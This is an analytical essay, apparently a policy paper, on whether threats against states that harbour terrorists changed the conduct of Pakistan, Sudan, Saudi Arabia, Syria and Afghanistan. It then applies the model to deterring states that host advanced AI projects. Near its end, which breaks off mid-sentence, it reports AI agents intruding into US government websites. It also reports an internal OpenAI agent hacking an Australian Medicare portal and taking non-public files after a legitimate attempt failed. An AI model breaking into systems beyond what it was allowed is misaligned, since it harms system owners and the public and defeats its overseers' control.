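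Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, Lashkar's founder, of financing terrorism in February 2020, and Lakhvi in January 2021. In May 2022 they convicted Sajid Mir, a senior Lashkar figure wanted by the FBI, and sentenced him to 15 years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2022*. Pakistani officials had reportedly claimed that Mir was dead. These convictions are further evidence that Pakistan had been able to act against Lashkar all along.

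The task force gave Pakistan a list of required steps and removed it from the grey list once it had completed them. Pakistan knew what it had to do and had reason to expect relief if it did, while Washington was less clear about both. The task force's demands were also narrower. They concerned money and prosecutions, and a government can jail a few leaders without dismantling their organisation. The State Department noted that Pakistan had still not kept its promise to dismantle all terrorist groups. Saeed remained in custody after the listing ended, but Azhar had not stood trial, and Pakistani officials said they did not know where he was.

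### The fighting of May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The Resistance Front claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India called the group a front for Lashkar and blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, including Lashkar's base at Muridke and Jaish's at Bahawalpur. The two countries then attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on May 10.

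Indian officials said the first strikes had killed more than 100 militants, while Pakistan said the dead were civilians. A statement in Azhar's name said that ten of his relatives had died at Bahawalpur. If the statement was genuine, his family was living openly at the headquarters of a group that Pakistan had banned 23 years earlier. That supports the charge of passive sponsorship but does not show that the Pakistani state ordered the Pahalgam attack.

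Prime Minister Narendra Modi then announced that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, a position very close to the harboring doctrine. India had already struck across the ceasefire line in 2016 and inside Pakistan in 2019, so Pakistan had good reason to expect punishment. But the fighting made the Pakistani army more popular. The government promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal that month, and Trump received him at the White House in June. If Pakistan's generals believe the crisis strengthened them, they have less reason to fear another one.

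In July 2025 the United States designated the Resistance Front a terrorist organisation and called it a front for Lashkar. That November a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. Indian police linked suspects to Jaish, but in the weeks that followed India did not strike Pakistan as it had in May. Indian officials have accused Lashkar and Jaish of rebuilding damaged sites and moving some camps farther from the border. Pakistan denies sheltering the groups, and independent evidence about the camps is scarce.

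## Sudan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Afghanistan: the threat against other causes

Pakistan faced an American ultimatum, Indian military pressure, aid conditions, financial monitoring and attacks at home, sometimes in the same year, so nobody can say with much confidence what effect each had. Four other governments faced a simpler mix of pressures. Sudan expelled bin Laden five years before Bush made his threat. Al-Qaida bombed Saudi Arabia in May 2003, so the kingdom's conduct can be compared before and after the attack. Syria at first feared an American invasion, then watched the American army struggle in neighboring Iraq. The Taliban refused a clear demand, lost power as a result and regained it twenty years later.

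### Sudan: a retreat that began in 1996

Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, took power in Sudan in 1989 with the backing of Hassan al-Turabi, an Islamist who wanted Khartoum to be a meeting place for revolutionaries. Bin Laden moved there soon afterwards. Hamas, Hezbollah and several Egyptian groups also had people in the country.

In June 1995 Egyptian gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, and three suspects escaped to Sudan. The UN Security Council demanded that Sudan extradite them and stop helping terrorists. Washington then delivered its own list of demands, and a few weeks later, in April 1996, the Council voted for diplomatic sanctions. In May Sudan made bin Laden leave, and he flew to Afghanistan.

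The timing points to isolation as the cause. Sudan's neighbours had turned against it, the Security Council backed the demands, and bin Laden left within a month of the Council's vote. But Sudan gave up less than it seemed to. It never produced the three suspects, and bin Laden was free to rebuild his network elsewhere. Sudanese officials later claimed they had offered to hand him to the United States, but *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) found no credible evidence of such an offer.

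The United States used force later, in August 1998, when it destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum with cruise missiles after al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Bashir pushed Turabi out of power in December 1999, and the government began regular talks with American counterterrorism officials in mid-2000. The strike may have helped to discredit Turabi, but the two men were also rivals for control of the state, and Bashir waited sixteen months after the strike to remove him. Either way, Sudan was already cooperating when Bush spoke to Congress in September 2001.

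The threat seems to have made Sudan's cooperation faster and deeper. Sudan arrested suspects and opened its files on the militants who had lived there in the 1990s, and in 2005 its intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, flew to Washington to meet the CIA. Bashir had good reason to be afraid, since Sudan was on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism and American missiles had hit his capital in 1998. But he could also hope for a reward. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on September 28, 2001, with the United States abstaining, so the new threat coincided with the first relief Sudan had received in years.

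The threat did not make Sudan drop every client. Hamas kept a presence in Khartoum, and Iranian weapons for Gaza passed through the country. Sudan blamed Israel for bombing an arms factory in the capital in 2012. It broke off relations with Iran only in January 2016, when it sided with Saudi Arabia, which it was asking for money.

Sudan kept cooperating partly because it hoped to leave the American list, although Washington repeatedly disappointed it. In late 2010 the Obama administration offered to remove Sudan as early as the following July if it let the south vote on independence and respected the result. The south voted and seceded, but Washington kept Sudan on the list because of fighting in other regions. Washington lifted most trade sanctions in 2017 but didn't take Sudan off the list until December 2020, twenty months after the army had overthrown Bashir. By then the new government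 had agreed to two conditions, neither of which concerned anything Sudan was doing for terrorists at the time. It would pay $335 million to victims of al-Qaida's attacks on the embassies and on an American warship, and it would establish relations with Israel.

Bashir's government cooperated for eighteen years and never received the main reward. A government cooperating only for that reward would have stopped. Bashir may have kept hoping for it, or have feared what Washington would do if he stopped. The simplest explanation is that he had little use for al-Qaida by then and lost nothing by helping the CIA against it. The threat therefore contributed little to Sudan's change, since it came after Sudan had already changed course and probably made an existing partnership closer.

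### Saudi Arabia: before and after the Riyadh bombings

Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudis, but Saudi Arabia was an American ally and never on the list of sponsors. It was accused of passive sponsorship, because Saudi charities and preachers raised money and found recruits for militants abroad and the government did little to stop them. Byman cites the al-Haramain Foundation, a large charity that was important to al-Qaida's fundraising and logistics before 2001, as an example of a powerful social group that can act against its government's wishes. Part of the problem may therefore have been the government's weak control over such groups.

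Saudi Arabia responded cautiously to September 11. It broke relations with the Taliban within two weeks. In March 2002 it joined the United States in freezing the funds of al-Haramain's branches in Bosnia and Somalia, and it announced closer supervision of charities. In Byman's account, public attention humiliated the royal family and made it "scramble to at least appear cooperative." *Terrorist Financing* (2002), a report by a Council on Foreign Relations task force, concluded that Saudi donors and charities had for years been al-Qaida's most important source of money, and that Saudi officials had ignored this.

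On May 12, 2003, suicide bombers attacked three housing compounds in Riyadh and killed more than two dozen people. Saudi militants loyal to al-Qaida kept carrying out attacks inside the kingdom for the next three years.

| | September 2001 to May 2003 | After the bombings |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Froze two foreign branches of al-Haramain; announced audits of charities | Banned cash collections in mosques and shops; restricted charities' transfers abroad; passed a law against terrorist financing; announced the closure of al-Haramain in 2004 |
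| Recruitment and preaching | Took few visible steps | Suspended or retrained hundreds of clerics; started a programme to persuade prisoners to give up violence |
| Militants at home | Made some arrests, mostly without publicity | Published lists of wanted men and hunted them down |

The second column shows a much greater effort. The government published a list of 26 wanted men in December 2003, and the security forces killed or captured nearly all of them within about two years. The 9/11 Commission also saw the bombings as the turning point, though it judged that cooperation was already significant before them.

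The bombings came only a month after American troops took Baghdad, so a defender of the threat could credit the invasion instead. But few Saudi princes probably expected the United States to invade an ally that supplied it with oil, and Washington had just announced that it would move most of its forces out of the kingdom. The police were also reacting to danger at home. Days before the bombings, they had raided a cell in Riyadh and published the names of 19 suspects.

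The fundraising that Saudi Arabia tolerated reveals more about its motives. Byman wrote in 2008 that parts of the Saudi clerical establishment were still raising money for Sunni radicals in Iraq who fought Shiites and Americans, while the government fought similar groups at home. If fear of the United States had driven the crackdown, stopping money for people killing American soldiers should have been the first priority. The government instead started with the militants who were attacking it, as a government protecting itself would.

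American pressure still had a limited effect. It made charities a subject of daily diplomacy, and in 2003 the two governments set up a joint task force on terrorist financing, which gave the Saudis plans and intelligence to use once they wanted them. But the United States was embarrassing and persuading an ally, and the threat to treat harboring states as hostile regimes explains very little of what Saudi Arabia did.

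### Syria: fighters for Iraq and the fear of invasion

Syria had been on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1979, mainly for supporting Palestinian groups and Hezbollah, and its army controlled much of Lebanon, but the United States treated it gently after September 11. According to JCPA, Bush said on October 11, 2001 that the Syrians had talked about how they could help against terrorism and that "we'll give them an opportunity to do so."

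Syria then gave the CIA valuable information about al-Qaida. Some of it came from Mohammed Haydar Zammar, a Syrian-born German imprisoned in Syria who had known the September 11 hijackers in Hamburg. The American diplomat William Burns said in 2002 that Syrian help had saved American lives. Syria gave up little by helping, because the regime had fought a Sunni Islamist revolt in the early 1980s and regarded al-Qaida as an enemy. Syria kept its ties to Hezbollah and the Palestinian groups.

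Syria's later conduct is a good test of credibility, because the danger of an American attack rose and fell within a few years while Bashar al-Assad stayed in power. The descriptions of that danger below are rough judgments based on public events.

| Period | Danger of an American attack | Syria's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to 2002 | Moderate | Shared intelligence on al-Qaida |
| March and early April 2003 | Rising quickly | Let volunteers travel to Iraq by the busload |
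| Mid-April to summer 2003 | At its highest | Closed the border for a time, turned away some Iraqi officials and curbed the Palestinian groups' offices |
| 2004 to mid-2006 | Falling | Let smuggling networks operate, but made some arrests |
| August 2006 to August 2007 | Low | Fighters crossed steadily |
| Late 2007 to 2008 | Low until an American raid in October 2008 | The flow fell sharply |

In March 2003 Syria helped men travel by bus to fight Americans in Iraq, which supports the view that the threat backfired. An American army was then approaching Syria's border, and a long war in Iraq would keep that army out of Damascus.

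Events over the next few weeks support the deterrence reading. Baghdad fell on April 9, American officials publicly accused Syria of sheltering Saddam's associates, and Secretary of State Colin Powell arrived on May 3 with a list of demands. Syria made several small concessions. They did not last, and most were easy to reverse, but they came when the threat was greatest.

After that the insurgency grew, and an invasion of Syria became less likely. On the first reading, fear of an attack had restrained Syria, so it should then have grown bolder. On the second, it had helped the insurgents only to protect itself, so it should have lost interest in helping them. Better evidence for this period comes from the Sinjar records, personnel files that American troops captured near Sinjar, Iraq, in October 2007. The Islamic State of Iraq, al-Qaida's front organisation there, had used them to register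 foreign recruits arriving from Syria.

*Al-Qa'ida's Foreign Fighters in Iraq* (Felter and Fishman 2007) analysed about 600 of these files, covering the year from August 2006, so the group was registering about 50 men a month. American commanders estimated that 80 to 110 foreign fighters entered Iraq each month in the first half of 2007, most of them through Syria. On that estimate, the records would cover about half of those who entered. Of the men whose nationality was recorded, 41 percent were Saudi and 19 percent Libyan. Saudi and Libyan citizens were therefore still going to Iraq to fight, although the Saudi government had been cracking down at home for three years and the Libyan government had given up terrorism.

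The traffic was thus heavy more than three years after the danger of invasion had peaked, which fits the deterrence reading better. Assad could let fighters through because Washington was unlikely to punish him. A defender of the backfire reading could reply that the danger was low because the insurgency kept the Americans busy, and that Assad wanted to keep it low. That argument is hard to test, because it explains Syrian help whether the threat is high or low.

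The Sinjar records do not show how much of this was policy. They list Syrian smugglers and coordinators, some of whom worked for money, but do not show who in the government protected them. No comparable monthly figures exist for 2003 to 2005, so the flow may have been higher then than in 2006.

By late 2007 the American estimate had fallen to about half its earlier level, and during 2008 it dropped to perhaps 20 a month. No new American threat preceded the decline. Iraqi Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaida, the United States had sent more troops, and the countries the recruits came from were watching travellers more closely. Syria also had growing reason to fear the jihadists. They attacked the American embassy in Damascus in 2006, and Syria blamed them for a car bomb that killed 17 people in the city in September 2008. American commandos crossed into Syria the following month and killed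 a leading smuggler, Abu Ghadiya, but most of the decline had already happened.

Each reading fits only part of the period. The threat produced a few weeks of concessions in 2003, but it probably also helped persuade Assad to open the border. Since the concessions were brief and militants kept crossing for years, the threat more likely increased Syrian support for militants in Iraq than reduced it. Washington had asked Assad to act against several groups at once and offered him little in return for his help in 2001 and 2002.

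### Afghanistan: the refusal of 2001

The United States had threatened the Taliban before September 2001. It fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan in August 1998, and its diplomats told the Taliban that Washington would hold them responsible for bin Laden's next attack. The Security Council also imposed sanctions in 1999 and 2000 to make the Taliban surrender him. In September 2001, the threatened punishment became larger and more certain.

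The threat did have some effect. On September 20 a council of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, refused to force him out. American bombing began on October 7, only seventeen days after Bush's speech to Congress. Taliban officials then offered to give bin Laden up on certain conditions. Bush, who did not want to let the Taliban stall, replied, as JCPA quotes him, "They must not have understood, I said no negotiations." Because he refused, nobody knows whether the offer was serious.

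In a radio interview that September, Omar said that surrendering bin Laden would mean the Taliban were no longer Muslims, and that if they had feared attack, they would have given him up after the earlier one. Omar had reason to sound defiant in public, but his conduct over the previous three years is consistent with this explanation.

Under the compliance condition, either a very strong commitment to bin Laden or a serious misjudgment of American power would explain Omar's refusal, and he may have had both. To illustrate with invented numbers, let C, the loss of the regime, be 100. If Omar saw a 90 percent chance of losing power if he refused and a 20 percent chance if he complied, complying would have reduced his expected loss by 70, so he could refuse only if he valued keeping faith with bin Laden at more than 70. If he thought that the Taliban could outlast the Americans as Afghans had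 outlasted the Soviet army, and so put the chance of losing power after a refusal at 50 percent, that threshold would fall to 30.

The Taliban lost Kabul in November and Kandahar, their last stronghold, in December. They were out of power for twenty years, and their leaders spent some of that time in Pakistan.

### The Doha promise and the house in Kabul

On February 29, 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The United States agreed to withdraw its troops within fourteen months. The Taliban promised to prevent anyone, including al-Qaida, from using Afghan soil "to threaten the security of the United States and its allies." They also agreed to stop such groups from recruiting, training and raising funds. They did not promise to break with al-Qaida or expel its members.

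The bargain combined a limited demand with a large reward, which is the right approach under the conditional reading, but the reward came too early. The Americans had delivered it by August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul, and after that they could withhold little except money and recognition.

In July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, in a house in Kabul. According to Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda expands its network of training camps in Afghanistan* (2024), a lieutenant of Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's interior minister, ran the house. The Taliban said they had not known al-Zawahiri was there, but it is hard to believe that Haqqani's circle did not know.

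The strike also showed how much the threat had shrunk since 2001, when the United States overthrew the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaida's leader. In 2022 it killed his successor, and the Taliban government carried on as before.

### What the UN monitors have found

The most regular evidence since then comes from a team of experts that reports to the Security Council on sanctions against the Taliban, al-Qaida and the Islamic State. The team relies heavily on what governments tell it, and some of those governments are parties to the dispute. Pakistan's ambassador chaired the committee that received the team's December 2025 report, although the experts write independently.

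The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) calls the Taliban's claim that no terrorist groups operate from Afghanistan "not credible". Many governments told the team that al-Qaida, the Pakistani Taliban, the Islamic State's Afghan branch and several smaller groups were present there. According to Amu TV's summary, senior al-Qaida commanders reportedly live in Kabul, where the Taliban host and support them but keep them under tight control.

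The team's findings published on August 10, 2026, covering mid-December to early June, were no better. Al-Qaida's strength in Afghanistan had not changed, according to Arab News' *UN says Taliban support fueled deadlier attacks in Pakistan* (2026). IANS's *UN report links November 2025 Red Fort blast to AQIS* adds that leaders of al-Qaida's South Asian branch were believed to be in Kabul and had reportedly received Afghan identity documents. The team recorded that the Delhi car bombing, which Indian police had first linked to Jaish-e-Mohammed, was officially attributed to this branch. In September the Washington Post reported at least eight al-Qaida training sites in Afghanistan since 2023, according to Khaama Press' *UN Warns ISIS-K Is Rebuilding Capabilities and Acquiring Drones*. If the Post is right, the Taliban have broken their promise at Doha to prevent training.

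The Taliban deny all the allegations. Their spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said that al-Qaida "does not exist at all" in Afghanistan and that intelligence services had invented them, according to Ariana News' *Mujahid rejects UN sanctions monitoring team’s report on foreign militant groups*.

Nobody has traced a large attack on the United States to Afghan soil since 2021. By Trager and Zagorcheva's standard, that could count as partial deterrence, because the Taliban let al-Qaida live and train in Afghanistan but perhaps not attack the United States. The tight control that Amu TV describes would fit this explanation, and memories of 2001 could be the reason for the Taliban's restraint. But al-Qaida is also much weaker than it was in 2001, and it may have neither the men nor the plans for such an attack.

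### The Pakistani Taliban and Pakistan's strikes

The Taliban's treatment of militant groups varies greatly with the groups' aims. They have fought the Islamic State's Afghan branch hard because it attacks them, but they help the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), who fought beside them against the Americans. Dawn's *TTP may morph into 'extra-regional threat'* describes a UN finding that the TTP gets preferential treatment and has about 6,000 fighters in Afghanistan, with safe houses, movement passes and weapons permits. According to Nukta, one government told the UN monitors that the Taliban pay the family of the TTP's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, three million afghanis (about $43,000) a month.

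Pakistan sheltered the Afghan Taliban during their insurgency and is now trying to coerce them as hosts of militants. The two countries fought along the border in October 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. Fighting resumed in February 2026, and on February 27 Pakistan declared that it was in an "open war" with Afghanistan (Hussain, 2026, *Pak says carried out air strikes at terror hideouts in Afghanistan*). Pakistani aircraft have struck repeatedly since, including in September (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Pakistan says airstrikes target militant hideouts in Afghanistan, killing 28*) and October (Arab News, 2026, *Pakistan defends Afghan strikes as self-defense, rejects Taliban’s civilian casualty allegations*).

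| Date in 2026 | Pakistan's account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Killed more than 270 Taliban fighters | Taliban: killed 55 Pakistani soldiers |
| June 9–10 | Killed 26 militants | Taliban: 13 civilians dead, 11 of them children |
| September 21 | Killed 28 people in militant hideouts | Taliban: three dead |
| October 1 | Killed 22 militants | UN mission: at least 10 civilians dead, most of them children |

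By September, the UN mission in Afghanistan had documented more than 1,100 civilian deaths and injuries from cross-border attacks that year, according to VOA's *Pakistan defends attacks on Afghanistan, denies civilian casualties* (2026). Pakistan says attacks from Afghan territory caused more than 3,500 casualties in 2026, but does not separate civilians from soldiers.

The pressure has had some effect on the Taliban. The August report found that they had moved about 2,000 Pakistani Taliban fighters and relatives away from the border. Their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, reportedly warned the group through intermediaries to stop attacking Pakistan or risk losing Taliban support. The warning, if he gave it, contradicts the public claim that the group had no such support. Both steps fall in a period that includes the February fighting, so Pakistani force is a plausible cause. But the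 steps were small. Even if all 2,000 had been fighters, two-thirds of the group's estimated strength would have stayed where it was.

The attacks on Pakistan continued. BolNews' *Pakistan Army strikes Afghan Taliban posts after infiltration attempt* (2026) reports that the Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies, a research group in Islamabad, counted 199 militant attacks in August and 225 in September, the third monthly rise in a row. Pakistan tends to strike after bad attacks, so strikes and attacks would rise together whatever effect the bombing had. The increase therefore does not prove that the strikes made things worse, but there is little sign that they have worked.

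Pearlman and Atzili would look first at whether the Taliban are able to comply, as they clearly are on some matters. The UN Security Council's December report credits a decree from Hibatullah with keeping opium poppy cultivation more than 95 percent below its 2022 peak, although many Afghan farmers had depended on the crop for their livelihood. But poppy farmers do not resist by force as an organised army would. The monitors thought that the Taliban were unlikely to confront the Pakistani Taliban and might be unable to. According to Dawn's *Kabul’s claim of denying militants safe haven called into question*, some senior Taliban now see the group as a liability while others still support it. The leadership values unity above everything else and a crackdown could divide the movement, so K, the harm it would suffer by breaking with the group, is high.

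Closed border crossings also cost about $1 million a day. The December report describes the Taliban as rulers who do not seek popular consent and are slow to respond to foreign opinion, even though they want recognition. Such a government can let its population bear the cost for a long time. By late October VOA was reporting closed borders, no trade and no negotiations.

In Afghanistan, the American threat failed in 2001, with almost no effect on the Taliban's conduct. The war then removed the Taliban from power for twenty years, but they returned in 2021 and again hosted many of the same militants. Since then, the threat may have discouraged attacks on America, though nobody can verify this.

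### Ranking the rival causes

Five other causes could explain why governments gave up militant groups: attacks at home, fading ideology, sanctions, hope of reward and the loss of the sponsor's own patron. The four cases support some of these explanations more than others.

| Rank | Cause | Sudan | Saudi Arabia | Syria | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks at home | Little support | Strong support | Some support, by 2008 | Strong support |
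| 2 | Fading ideology | Good support after 1999 | Little support | Little support | Good support: zeal lasted, and so did the shelter |
| 3 | Sanctions | Strong support in 1996 | Not tested | Evidence against | Evidence against |
| 4 | Hope of reward | Some support | Little support | Some support in 2001–2002 | Evidence against |
| 5 | Lost patrons | Little support | Not tested | Evidence against | Evidence against |

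Attacks at home rank first among the causes because they explain both when a government starts fighting militants and which ones it fights. Saudi Arabia moved against the cells that were bombing Riyadh but was slower to stop money going to militants in Iraq. The Taliban fight the Islamic State while housing al-Qaida, and Pakistan made the same kind of distinction among its own militants. For Washington, the drawback is that this motive does not protect people whom the militants attack in other countries.

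Fading ideology explains why Sudan did not go back to its old clients after Turabi fell, and Omar's continued commitment explains why he would not surrender his. Ideology explains the timing of Sudan's break less well, since Turabi was still powerful when Sudan expelled bin Laden. It does not explain the conduct of Assad, who worked with Islamists he disliked because they were useful.

Sanctions have the best single result, Sudan's expulsion of bin Laden in 1996, but also two clear failures. The Taliban kept bin Laden through two rounds of UN sanctions, and fighters kept crossing from Syria into Iraq after the United States restricted trade with Syria in 2004. The difference may lie in what was demanded and which countries took part. Sudan's neighbours supported a specific demand that its government could meet without losing power. Mullah Omar thought that giving up bin Laden would destroy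 what the Taliban stood for, and the United States acted alone in its 2004 measures against Syria.

In Sudan, the effect of hoped-for rewards is hard to separate from the effect of sanctions, because the main reward was having the sanctions lifted. Syria is a more useful case because it helped Washington partly in the hope of better relations and stopped when relations did not improve. The Taliban, however, received what they most wanted at Doha and kept sheltering al-Qaida, so a reward that Washington had no way to take back had little effect.

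These cases offer almost no support for the idea that states stop sponsoring terrorism because they lose a patron, although that may explain more of the decline around 1990. Syria lost its Soviet backer in 1991 and remained a sponsor for decades. In September 2001 the Taliban lost Saudi Arabia's recognition and Pakistan's open support within days of each other. Omar acknowledged in the same radio interview that this time they had no friend left, but he still refused to give up bin Laden.

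## What the record implies for deterring states that host AI projects

The threat of 2001 worked best on governments that lost little by giving in, such as Sudan and Pakistan, which acted against al-Qaida. A state that hosts a developer of the most advanced AI would usually lose a great deal by giving in. A few writers still want governments to threaten such states, because they fear that an AI system could escape its makers' control or give one country power over all the others.

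### Who has proposed such threats

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made the best-known proposal in 2025. They argue that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control of an extremely capable one. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage AI projects that pose these dangers, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both.

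The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further in Time magazine in 2023. He called for an international ban on developing advanced AI and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even in a country that had not joined it. His proposal is closer to the harboring doctrine because it would punish a state for what it allows on its territory.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats mutual deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding it up. But the paper considers it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, and warns that threats of sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

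Other proposals avoid force. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says that people worried about AI safety have suggested either slowing China's AI development or making a deal with it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants both. He would restrict chip exports and stop Chinese firms from training their models on the output of American ones, but also negotiate a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons.

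None of these writers seems to cite the harboring doctrine, so any lesson from it for AI is an inference. The inference is easiest to draw for MAIM, which has a similar weakness to Bush's speech, which left unclear whose terrorism counted. MAIM threatens careful and careless hosts alike, so a government could not make itself safe by running its projects well. It would have to keep its AI below the level its rivals considered too powerful, and they might disagree about what that level was.

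Most of this would also be compellence rather than deterrence, because the United States and China are already building advanced AI.

### The compliance condition for an AI host

A host state complies if (p1 − p0) × C is greater than B + K. Each term is different when the host shelters an AI company instead of a militant group.

B, the value of the project, is probably much larger. A militant group gives a government some leverage over a neighbour, while advanced AI could bring both economic growth and military power. It also protects its host from a rival's AI, much as Iran believed its militias deterred its enemies. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).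 The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. Both governments therefore want to avoid falling behind, whatever they think of the technology's dangers.

K, the harm a government would suffer by breaking with the developer, is harder to judge. A company will not bomb schools when the government turns on it, and the police can easily find its offices. But the government would lose investment and tax revenue, and the engineers might move to a friendlier country. A strong state can absorb these losses, and it has the police, courts and authority that Pearlman and Atzili found Lebanon lacked.

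A strong state may still not know what its companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that the American and Chinese governments would both first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Without such rules, a government could fail to stop a dangerous project because nobody had told it about the danger. Its rivals would find it hard to distinguish this from deliberate inaction, as outsiders did with passive sponsors of terrorism.

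The probability of punishment, p1, is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a rival acts on what it detects. A large data centre is easy to see and uses a great deal of electricity, but rivals cannot tell from its size what the developer is training. Even if they detected a project, few governments would attack the United States or China, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

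Nuclear weapons do not reduce p1 to zero. Musharraf gave in to Washington in 2001 partly because he feared for Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2025 even though both countries had nuclear weapons. But Pakistan could not have struck the United States in 2001, and India's attack was limited, so neither case suggests that a rival could safely destroy the most valuable industry of an equal power.

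A host that stops needs assurance against two dangers. The first is that a rival attacks it anyway (p0). Qaddafi gave up his weapons programmes only after he received a promise that this would not happen, and his fall in 2011 made such promises harder to believe. The second is that the rival keeps building AI. LawAI argues that if American companies paused on their own, the risk would come from Chinese models instead, and those models would eventually overtake the American ones. Falling behind a rival belongs in B because it is part of what the host gives up by stopping.

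### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B = 60, K = 8, C = 100, p1 = 0.60 and p0 = 0.05. The host would avoid an expected punishment of 55 by complying but would give up 68, so it does not comply. In the first example of a militant group, a threat half as likely to be carried out was enough because the group was worth only 10.

The table changes one or more terms and leaves the rest as they were.

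| Change | Punishment avoided | B + K | Host complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 68 | No |
| Perfect assurance against attack (p0 = 0) | 60 | 68 | No |
| Stopping the developer costs nothing (K = 0) | 55 | 60 | No |
| Punishment more likely (p1 = 0.75) | 70 | 68 | Yes |
| Heavier punishment (C = 130) | 71.5 | 68 | Yes |
| Heavier punishment, poorer assurance (C = 130, p0 = 0.15) | 58.5 | 68 | No |
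| Rival verifiably stops too (B = 25) | 55 | 33 | Yes |
| Narrow demand, weak threat (B = 15, K = 3, p1 = 0.25) | 20 | 18 | Yes |

The result reverses if p1 is above 0.73, C is above about 124, or B is below 47, with the other values held fixed. A promise not to attack is not enough here, even if the host fully believes it. Libya differed because its programme was worth less to Qaddafi than an advanced AI industry would be to its host.

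In theory, a heavier punishment deters more, but it can also make states doubt that they will be spared if they comply, which is the assurance dilemma. In the table, raising p0, the probability of being punished despite complying, from 0.05 to 0.15 cancels the gain from the heavier punishment.

The largest improvement comes from stopping the rival as well. Suppose that 25 of the project's 60 points are what it earns the host directly and 35 are protection against falling behind. Let q be the chance that the rival secretly carries on. Complying then costs the host 25 + 35q + 8, and it complies if

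55 > 33 + 35q

which holds for any q below about 0.63. The host can accept a fairly high risk of cheating as long as the threat is strong. But if p1 is only 0.40, which is more realistic against a nuclear power, the avoided punishment falls to 35 and q has to be below 0.06. The weaker the threat, the better the inspections need to be.

The narrow demand in the last row could be a rule against releasing experimental AI systems onto the internet without safeguards. The host gives up little by accepting it, so even a weak threat is enough. Trade penalties might work, without any threat of a missile strike.

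The same numbers show why a host might hide its work. Its expected result is 60 − 60 = 0 if it carries on openly and −8 − 5 = −13 if it complies. If the developer can move the project underground and halve p1 to 0.30, the host gets 60 − 30 = 30, minus any losses from secrecy. It will hide the project if those losses are less than 30. Without the threat, it would have had no reason to hide anything.

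### What the four readings predict

If the harboring doctrine did deter sponsors, states that host AI projects should hold back soon after an explicit threat, and those most exposed to it should hold back most. They would probably give up the most alarming projects and continue with smaller ones, as Trager and Zagorcheva expect of terrorism's sponsors. The best support for this prediction is Syria's brief concessions in spring 2003. But Assad had an American army on his border, and no government can put the United States or China in that position. The prediction is more plausible for smaller countries that depend on foreign chips.

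The other-causes reading suggests that hosts would ignore foreign threats and act after an AI system had harmed their own people. This prediction rests mainly on Saudi Arabia's crackdown after the Riyadh bombings. The Saudi case applies fairly well to AI hosts, since a shock at home can change even a powerful government's mind. But an AI host might then fix the systems that had hurt its own citizens and neglect the danger to foreigners, much as the Saudis were slow to stop money going to militants in Iraq.

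Washington's response to an AI incident has already had a mild test. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into websites of American universities, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Two months later Bessent was still stressing the need to stay ahead of China. No one is known to have been hurt, so the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a disaster.

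If the conditional reading is right, hosts would accept only limits that were narrow and easy to check, and only in exchange for something. Libya is again the main case, along with Pakistan's prosecution of Lashkar leaders while the country was on the financial "grey list". The leading AI hosts are more capable than either country, which helps. But verification is harder, because inspectors could count and remove Libya's centrifuges, whereas a developer can keep a copy of a finished AI model.

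If the backfire reading is right, a threatened host will work faster and more secretly. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, Qaddafi moved his nuclear programme further underground, and by the arithmetic above, an AI host has the same incentive. Hiding enormous data centres would be expensive, so the host might protect them better instead. *Against racing to AGI* warns about this situation, in which only a missile threat is left.

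For all four predictions, the balance of power is less favourable to the coercer than it was in 2001. The United States, which invented the harboring doctrine, is now a leading host of AI projects, so a doctrine that held hosts responsible would apply to the United States too.

### Australia and the OpenAI agent

In June 2026 an internal AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and took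 public and non-public files.

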